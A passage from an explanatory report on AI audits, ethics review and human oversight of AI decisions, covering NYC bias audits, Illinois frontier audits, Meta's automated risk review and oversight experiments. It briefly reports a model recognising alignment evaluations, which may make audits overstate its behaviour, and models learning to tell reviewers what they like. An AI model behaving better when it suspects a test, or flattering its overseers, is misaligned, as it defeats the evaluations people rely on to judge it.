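A larger study found more low ratios and more reasons to distrust the high ones. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Some of the audits were nearly useless as evidence about a real employer. Auditors may pool data from several companies that use the same tool. They may also use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and in at least one case the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator.

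Missing information was a much more common problem, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software in the earlier example also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, it advanced 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and the figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Even so, many employers that reported ratios of 0.8 or higher can't rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

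### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints, an approach poorly suited to a tool that applicants may not know exists. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The press release, reposted by the website 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

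Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that conducts bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The department has also gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general. Better enforcement should lead more employers to publish their audits, but it won't make the audits more informative, because random test data and missing demographic records are problems even among employers that do publish.

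### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that they will be annual and apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company that qualifies later gets 90 days.

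Auditors will need expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says they must judge whether the company substantially complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies of this size, which may worry more about the published report.

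The Act avoids some of New York City's mistakes. A company can't avoid an audit by saying that a manager makes the final decision, and the state receives the results directly, so nobody has to search careers pages for them. But the companies largely set the criteria. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), each developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, and the auditors check whether the company follows it. A developer that promises less could therefore pass more easily. New York State's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry.

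### Criteria that auditors don't choose, and models that notice the test

An accurate audit can still leave open the main question of whether a system should be used. Clearview AI advertised that its software was 100% accurate across all demographic groups under a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. This didn't address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected photos of people's faces. Likewise, an impact ratio of 1 doesn't settle whether an employer should use software to rank applicants. People also have to decide which errors matter most and which measure of fairness to use, because test results don't determine either.

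Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures, so that companies can't choose flattering ones. This would help when a company tests only what it does well, but it would also let the auditor, an unelected private firm, decide how much safety is enough. Defenders of audit have a stronger argument when they say that a board or a legislature should make that decision using an auditor's figures. Without those figures, the board would be in the same position as the bank that called its risk "medium".

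The figures also go out of date, because developers can change a model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, whereas New York City accepts an audit for a year.

The most capable models are also harder to audit because they may recognise a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a recent model often considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but if it behaves better, the audit will overstate how well it behaves for users. To check, auditors would have to compare their test results with records of the model's ordinary work. The developer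 holds those records and may have good reasons not to share them, such as its customers' privacy.

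## The view that review should be lighter and faster

The proposals so far would all give organisations more to do before they use an AI system, or more to check while they use it. AstraZeneca's ethics audit took about 2,000 person-hours. Critics think supporters of review consider the harm done by bad systems but overlook the harm people suffer while they wait for good ones. They also doubt that committees are consistent or thoughtful enough to justify the wait. Much of their evidence comes from institutional review boards, which have judged medical and social research for decades.

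### The cost of waiting

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, takes this view furthest in his book *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He argues that review boards do little to protect research subjects, while delaying and deterring studies that could save lives. If a hospital adopts an AI tool for detecting sepsis and it misses a case, the patient's family can complain, but if a committee spends six months reviewing a tool that works, the families of patients who die in the meantime will probably never learn of the delay. Committee members who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be slow.

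Slow approval can also make research worse. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, says that researchers whose grants are running out may rush their studies once they are approved.

Waits for review decisions vary widely. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* tracked two studies that needed approval from boards at several sites. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, but individual decisions took from 0 to 139 days. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months because of applications to many separate boards.

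Boards are also expensive. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 report that put a board's budget at between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on its staff and number of studies. One leading American centre told them it spent around $4.5 million in 2024.

Review boards directly cause only part of the delay. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) tracks a single hospital improvement study through the boards of 14 sites. The boards took 14 days on average to approve it, but the local researchers had already taken 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the regulations held the researchers up, so critics can still attribute some of that earlier delay to the rules.

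### One proposal, different answers

The 14 boards also handled the same study differently. Twelve used expedited review, in which one or two members can approve a study without a full meeting, while two took it to the full board. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants.

Individual ethicists can differ just as much. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, describes how two trained ethicists reviewed a proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about young girls and beauty products. One raised five issues and the other ten, but they had only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. The university's board had already approved the project as exempt from full review. Two reviewers are too few to show how often ethicists disagree, and the longer list isn't necessarily the better one. But a researcher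 who consulted only the first ethicist would have heard nothing about possible harm to the community.

Inconsistency is a better argument for coordinating reviews than for dropping them. In the study of vulnerable populations, the researchers first got approval from the coordinating site's board, then sent that decision to the other boards. This helped reduce the number of changes those boards wanted, and some accepted the decision without a new review. Published precedents, which Llopis and colleagues want for AI, might have a similar effect.

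Critics also think boards reward people for filling in forms. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) summarises objections dating back to the 1960s, collected by the historian Zachary Schrag. The critics say that boards lack expertise in the fields they judge, bring their own biases, let paperwork replace ethical debate, and apply informed consent too rigidly. An anthropologist who spends a year in a village, for example, can't sensibly ask everyone who stops to chat for a signature.

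Forms for AI projects can have the same fault. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* criticises a pilot in which researchers answered extra questions about their AI systems, including how transparent the systems were. Reviewers had no criteria for judging the answers. The pilot's organisers reported how easy reviewers found the assessment but didn't show that the questions had changed any decisions or protected anyone better.

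### Lighter rules in Washington and Brussels

The American government has tried to cut back review without abandoning it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's policy on federal AI with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum tells agencies to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, this category replaces two earlier ones, one for systems that affect rights and one for systems that affect safety.

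A system is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test such a system before deployment, train its overseers, provide ways for a person to intervene, and offer appeals or other remedies to the people affected. They must also complete an impact assessment, before and throughout deployment, that covers the system's expected benefit as well as its effects. This partly answers Schneider's complaint, because an agency has to write down what the public would lose without the system.

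Agencies must stop or pause a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless they get a waiver and publish a justification for it. At the National Archives, the chief AI officer may grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". The law firm HWG finds that the new policy keeps many of the old procedures, such as public inventories of AI uses, but generally puts less emphasis on discrimination, civil rights and the environment.

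The definition also gives agencies a way to avoid the high-impact label. The federal personnel office, OPM, explains that certain uses of AI in hiring are presumed to be high-impact. An agency can rebut this by telling its chief AI officer in writing that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. This will sometimes be true, but an agency could also make the claim about software that ranks applicants, on the grounds that an official signs off on each ranking. Employers in New York City can similarly avoid a bias audit by keeping a manager in charge.

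Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The reclassified cases are the hardest to interpret, since an agency may have corrected a mistake or found an easier way to comply.

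In Europe, the case for lighter rules rests largely on savings. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a digital simplification package that it forecast would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, which includes the Omnibus that has since postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but also deals with matters such as data protection and cookies. It doesn't include the cost of any harm that an assessment would have prevented.

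### Meta's automated risk review

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to have employees review almost every new feature for risks such as breaches of privacy or harm to minors. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team asks for advice, but no longer by default.

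Meta said the change would simplify decisions and that it would audit the automated ones. It told Fortune (2025) that AI would take over only "low-risk decisions", but internal documents obtained by NPR showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, as long as people checked its work.

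Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the privacy association IAPP: "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said the company was writing down decisions it could make in advance and having software apply them. He gave the example of data deletion, where people write the rules and a system checks each new product against them. Issues the rules don't cover go to a person.

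Automating review is reasonable for data deletion, where reviewers would otherwise repeat the same instructions thousands of times. It is much harder to write a rule in advance for whether a new feature will make teenagers miserable. Automated review also depends on what the product team notices when it fills in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Automation could therefore lead to the same thoughtless form-filling that critics dislike in committees.

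In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk division. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) says that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks. Meta can't abolish the reviews. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* explains that the current risk organisation stems from a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which came with a $5 billion fine and binds the company until 2039.

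By March 2026 Meta had gone further. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI now does the first pass in most cases and experts double-check it. The software fills in documents and looks for problems while developers are still writing code, and Meta wants manual work to become "the fallback". Protti says the company now finds risks earlier and applies its standards more consistently across tens of thousands of reviews a year. Earlier warnings would be an advantage over a committee that sees only the finished product, but Protti gives no figures for how many risks the software misses. Meta could estimate this by having people review a random sample of projects without seeing the software's answers, then comparing the two.

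### AI tools that read ethics applications

Universities are trying similar software on a smaller scale. Researchers at Appalachian State University can upload a draft application and receive comments on inconsistencies, clarity and whether the study might be exempt, according to the university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*. The review board still makes the decision.

Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee in Austria, built EthicAlly for social scientists, many of whom have no committee to consult. The researcher selects a field and a country and pastes in the proposal. The software sends this to Anthropic's model Claude with a long set of instructions, which Claude drafted and Grohmann refined. Within about a minute, the researcher gets a report that compares the proposal with standards such as the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, suggests changes,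 and rates the ethical risk from 1 to 5.

For a first test, Grohmann had ChatGPT write 25 fictional proposals, each containing a specified ethical problem. EthicAlly identified the problem in 24. In one proposal, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward and promised that taking part was voluntary. EthicAlly flagged that patients who depend on the surgeon for treatment may not feel free to refuse. It missed the problem in a plan to encourage homeless people into work. Grohmann saw the plan as pressure to conform, but concedes that many human reviewers would have missed this too. These results are promising, but problems may be easier to find in proposals written around them than in real applications.

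Hey and colleagues ran a real proposal through two models five times each. All ten reports included the three issues that both ethicists had raised, and seven also included data security, which neither ethicist had raised. None covered the environmental impact of using AI or whether the project counted as research on human subjects. Every report listed between six and nine issues, and they suspect that this reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal itself. If so, a researcher with a harmless project might still get a list of eight concerns.

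Other tools screen applications for the board. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models to extract information from Japanese clinical trial documents, running each task ten times. Both models described the research design correctly every time. GPT-4o got the aims and background fully right in 80% of attempts, and the older GPT-4 did so in 30%. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants each time, but with ordinary instructions it listed between three and eight. One person graded the answers, and the test didn't cover ethical judgement.

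*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested how well three AI products could check the information sheets in six clinical trial applications against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Claude was the most accurate and took about seven minutes, compared with 23 for Microsoft's Copilot. Two reviewers who didn't know which product had written each answer rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", against 45% of Copilot's.

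Newer models would probably do better on these tests. But the tests measured how well the software reads documents and spots issues, and a committee could still make worse decisions with its help. Hosseini and colleagues want people to make every final decision because ethical review involves value judgements. They also worry about confidentiality, since an application may name a tribal community that the published study would leave anonymous.

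Giving a person the final say may not be enough. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* considers software that sorts applications by risk. Such software relies on visible proxies for ethical principles, such as a well-written consent form for real consent. Reviewers are supposed to notice when a proxy is misleading, but they may trust the software too much, and a model that learns from their feedback may learn to produce answers they like. The proposed remedies include training reviewers to recognise these weaknesses, which would take some of the time the software saves. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a further worry that commercial review boards may care more about efficiency.

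### When a quick review is enough

Institutional review boards already handle most applications without a full meeting. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% were expedited and only 3% went to the full board, according to the university's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that the median time in one quarter was 22 days for full-board reviews, 5 for expedited ones and 7 for exempt ones. Expedited reviews can still be slow, and one took 108 days.

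Reviewers of AI projects can sort them in the same way. China, for example, lets two committee members handle minor cases. *Streamlining IRB review* proposes matching the level of review to the project's stage. A team training a model on old medical records would get a lighter review than one whose model influences the treatment of patients.

How fast a review needs to be depends on how long a harmful system would otherwise stay in use. Suppose a good hospital tool prevents ten serious errors a month and a bad one causes ten. A three-month review of a good tool allows 30 errors that the tool would have prevented. If the hospital would take two years to notice and withdraw a bad tool, blocking it prevents 240. Reviews then prevent more errors than they allow if more than one tool in nine is bad.

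| Length of review | Time a bad tool would stay in use without review | Share of bad tools above which review is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 years | 11% |
| 1 week | 2 years | 1% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 75% |

The example generously assumes that reviewers catch every bad tool. If they caught half, the 11% in the first row would rise to 20%. The critics are right about systems that a hospital can watch closely and switch off within weeks. For those, a long review does more harm than good unless most of the tools are bad, and the hospital would do better to launch carefully and monitor the results.

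Public systems often stay in use much longer. Poland's employment offices used their profiling algorithm for about five years, and the law behind SyRI had been in force for about six when the court ruled against it. After that long, some of the people a system has misjudged can't get back what they lost.

Late correction can also cost a company far more than a review. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its data privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That is more than 5,000 times the $4.5 million a year that the review board at that leading American centre costs, though the case wasn't about automated reviews and a review might not have prevented what happened.

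## Can the people operating a system catch its ethical failures?

The case for light review depends on somebody noticing a bad system soon after launch. Usually that person must be someone who works with it, such as a recruiter who reads the rankings or a caseworker who sees the risk scores. If these people reliably notice when a system treats someone unfairly, a committee that examines it beforehand adds much less. Green concluded from earlier experiments that they often fail to notice. Two more recent large studies of professionals differ from each other on this point.

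### Biased advice for recruiters and bankers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run largely from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so in February 2023 they had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, which stood in for a loan, they received 100 tokens worth €4.30, invested them to get 300, and chose how many to send back.

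The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Their accuracy was 84.5%, compared with about 91% for the generic models, although both figures may be too high because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate group of applicants.

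In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

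The professionals seldom did what the models recommended. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones. Most would have earned more by always following either. Yet the advice still changed whom they favoured:

| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
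|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Oversight therefore failed in two ways. The professionals didn't stop the generic models from disadvantaging women, despite the warning, and they added a bias of their own even when the advice was fair. In preferences stated before they made any choices, Germans tended to favor German applicants and Italians tended to favor Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether the advice was fair, biased or absent.

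Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they rarely learn whether a decision turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but a recruiter who thinks this way could spot an unfair recommendation and accept it anyway. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that deals with the biases of people, software and organisations together.

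### Social workers with a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result from child protection in one American county. Every weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers each decide which reported families to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult an algorithm for some families but not for others. The algorithm gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years, based on child welfare records that the workers could already look up. The teams did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it.

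Using hospital records, Grimon and Mills found that children in the group where teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were about half as large when the teams had the score, but the reductions weren't statistically significant by the usual standards, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. The evidence on investigations is firmer. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after allowing for differences in risk. Having the score led them to investigate low-scoring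 Black children significantly less often, and the researchers detected no offsetting rise in harm.

Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone, because letting it decide was legally and practically impossible. They simulated this instead, and estimated that workers with the score would do better than the algorithm alone on both efficiency and fairness. The algorithm alone might have led to too many investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. The claim that people and algorithm together produce smaller disparities than either alone therefore rests on two comparisons, one statistically uncertain and the other simulated. The fall in injuries is stronger evidence. The study belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, although Grimon and Mills registered their experiment in advance.

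The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score helped because workers spent less effort searching through a family's history and more on what the score left out, such as who was in the family and what had changed since the last report. The gains were mostly in the more complex cases. Workers also didn't simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores, apparently because another visit may not do much good even when a child is at high risk.

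### Why the two results may differ

Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately built the models on the same characteristics they showed the recruiters and bankers, so the professionals had no information that the models lacked. The social workers, by contrast, could supplement the score with the caller's allegation, criminal justice records and notes from past investigations. The professionals in the European experiment said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which they couldn't do from a table of six characteristics.

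The participants' expertise also differed, even though both studies used professionals. A recruiter may be good at hiring accountants without knowing how to predict someone's speed at addition from their age and income. The social workers were doing their normal job, in teams. The algorithm improved fairness more when the teams were larger, perhaps because a colleague can question a hasty judgement.

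The stakes also differed greatly. A bad choice cost a recruiter a few euros, while a social worker's mistake could leave a child with an abusive parent. The recruiters' pay depended only on performance, and the generic models were more accurate, so anyone who resisted those models' bias toward men could expect to earn less.

The trial shows that experienced teams can use a reasonably good score without following it mechanically. It doesn't show whether they would notice a bad one, because the social workers did not face a deliberately discriminatory algorithm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where a person spots a faulty output and decides whether to override it, from synergy, where a person and a machine together outperform either alone. The trial is evidence of synergy, and a bank shouldn't take it as proof that its loan officers will detect errors. Neither study varied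 these features one at a time, so we can't say which of them mattered most.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS took its conditions for effective oversight from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only with all four of the following:

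- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars on an uneventful night shift may lose this simply because their mind wanders.
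- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to reject highly ranked students of colour.

The first three together are roughly what philosophers require to hold a person morally responsible for something. On this account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

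In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals could choose either applicant and knew how the model worked, and nothing suggests that they were inattentive, so the weak point seems to have been their intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same problem with a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. An employer could assign the two duties to different people. Better job design may also help a little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but it concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone whose interests conflict with good oversight.

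Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them pay closer attention, but it can also discourage them from overriding the system. If they have to file a report only when they override it, accepting its output is easier.

The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash and felt they knew less about the situation.

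A company can't use the four conditions as a pass-or-fail test, because each is a matter of degree and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. For example, a recruiter with a working override button, a day's training and 300 applications to read before the evening arguably meets every condition to some extent.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is most likely when a system is usually right, because it then makes sense for people to trust the output and focus on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Improving a system can therefore make its overseers worse at catching the remaining errors.

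An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, who in 2018 became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

Gaudeul and colleagues found the opposite problem, known as algorithm aversion. The professionals in their study mostly disregarded the models, including the fair ones. This makes training harder to design, because a warning to trust the machine less might have helped the driver of that car but would have made the recruiters' decisions less fair. It may be better to have people form their own view before they see the output, so that it can't influence their first impression. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that this partly works, though people like such systems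 less.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it appears to be the first provision of EU law to refer explicitly to a cognitive bias. But many causes of automation bias, such as workload and motivation, depend on the deployer, whose managers decide how the overseers work.

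Enforcing the duty would also be difficult. A recruiter who accepts the software's recommendation may have relied on it blindly or agreed with it after careful thought, and the file looks the same either way. Suppose a recruiter accepts 95 of 100 recommendations. If only the five overridden recommendations were bad, the recruiter caught every bad one, but if 20 were bad, at least 15 got through. A court can't tell these situations apart without knowing which recommendations were bad, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the right outcome is difficult or even impossible to establish for many decisions. For example, a rejected applicant can't show how well they would have done the job.

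Awareness, by contrast, is easy to document with a training slide. The European experiment gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, because the professionals who received discriminatory advice knew that the advice could lead them to discriminate. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the possibility of regulating automation bias itself as a risk. In the meantime, they want the technical standards that support the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

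### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

So far the overseer has had at least a few minutes per decision, but AI agents may leave much less. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that financial rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that relying on a person to check every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, an override available for only a split second gives the overseer hardly any causal power.

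Breeden mentioned market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches as one possible safeguard for trading by AI agents. Some experts worried that switching off a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The minutes record a February meeting at which experts from banks, technology firms and universities gave their personal views. One member thought that errors might become hard to detect, and that firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time rather than its outputs.

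Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, have similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that they consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. According to the article, regulators regard checks on individual outputs as inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI and want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process.

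In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a draft of 12 sound practices for financial institutions, which it does not intend as an international standard. The law firm Freshfields says the draft lists six forms of human oversight, from people approving every decision to people handling only exceptions. Firms should choose among them based on how important, risky and autonomous each use is. The final report came out in October, according to the Bank of Japan.

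Not every supervisor wants fewer individual checks. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) quotes an official named Merkeviciute, who says that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at many points in the chain of AI processes. This can be reconciled with Breeden's view, because a loan application can wait a few hours for review and a trading agent's next order can't. But more checkpoints mean more work, and if a bank adds them without hiring anyone, its staff may end up approving results without examining them.

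These are officials' judgements, and none of them reports an experiment on how well people supervise agents.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, it should be tested in each one. The article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It therefore proposes including randomised controlled trials in conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under this proposal, nobody should use a system in its tested form if people could not prevent its biases. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but does not require such a trial.

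A provider could run such a trial by planting errors among ordinary cases. For hiring software, it might give recruiters 200 applications, 20 of them ranked unfairly, and count how many of the 20 rankings they corrected. It would also have to count how many of the 180 sound rankings they wrongly changed, because someone who overrides everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Repeating the trial with a group that had no software would show whether people do better with the software than without it.

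The two experiments show how hard this is to test well. A laboratory test may make staff look worse than they are by leaving out information they would use at work. It may also make them look better, because people who know they are being tested tend to concentrate. A trial in real use avoids much of this distortion, but even with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills could not determine what happened to the disparities, so a town with a few hundred cases a year could not do so alone.

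A provider also can't know how many files each deployer will expect an overseer to read. A test before sale can show that oversight is possible, but each deployer would still have to check that its own staff manage it on an ordinary working day. Several small deployers could pool their results if they use the system in similar ways.

### What an overseer can see in one case

An overseer has the best chance of catching a failure that shows up in an individual case file. For example, the system may have used another person's record, misread a foreign qualification, or missed that a violent parent has moved out. The social workers seem to have been good at correcting errors of the last kind. Such corrections take time and a source of information other than the system's output.

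Unequal treatment of groups is much harder to see. Suppose again that hiring software advances 50% of men and 40% of women who are equally qualified. If a recruiter looks at ten men and ten women, there is about a 41% chance that at least as many women as men will advance. Nothing would look wrong to the recruiter, who might also find a plausible reason for each rejection. The problem becomes visible only to someone with the combined records. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the software would advance about 500 men and 400 women, and a gap of that size is almost certainly not due to chance.

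This also applies to the overseers' own biases. A recruiter who prefers candidates from their own country may sincerely believe that each of them gave a better interview. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign the monitoring of group fairness to people who review many decisions over days or weeks. They need a record of what the software recommended and what the overseer then did, because the final decisions alone won't show where a bias came in.

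Neither kind of record shows whether the system's purpose is acceptable. Overseers may well be the first to have moral doubts about a system, because they meet the people it affects. But the social workers in the trial could decide only which families to visit. Others had to decide whether the agency should score families at all, and Grimon and Mills note that some American states have held back from such tools because of concerns about bias.

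## What should reviewers examine that lawyers and auditors do not?

An ethics board could take up the questions that overseers can't settle from single cases. Lawyers and auditors already work on parts of these questions, so the board needs to know what is left to examine. Two international documents offer lists, one from a United Nations agency and one from the bodies that write technical standards.

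### Two lists

In 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) turns the recommendation into a long questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. Officials start on it before choosing a supplier. They can send the questions they can't answer to the companies bidding for the contract, and weigh the replies when choosing between them. Companies have more reason to answer before the contract is awarded than after.

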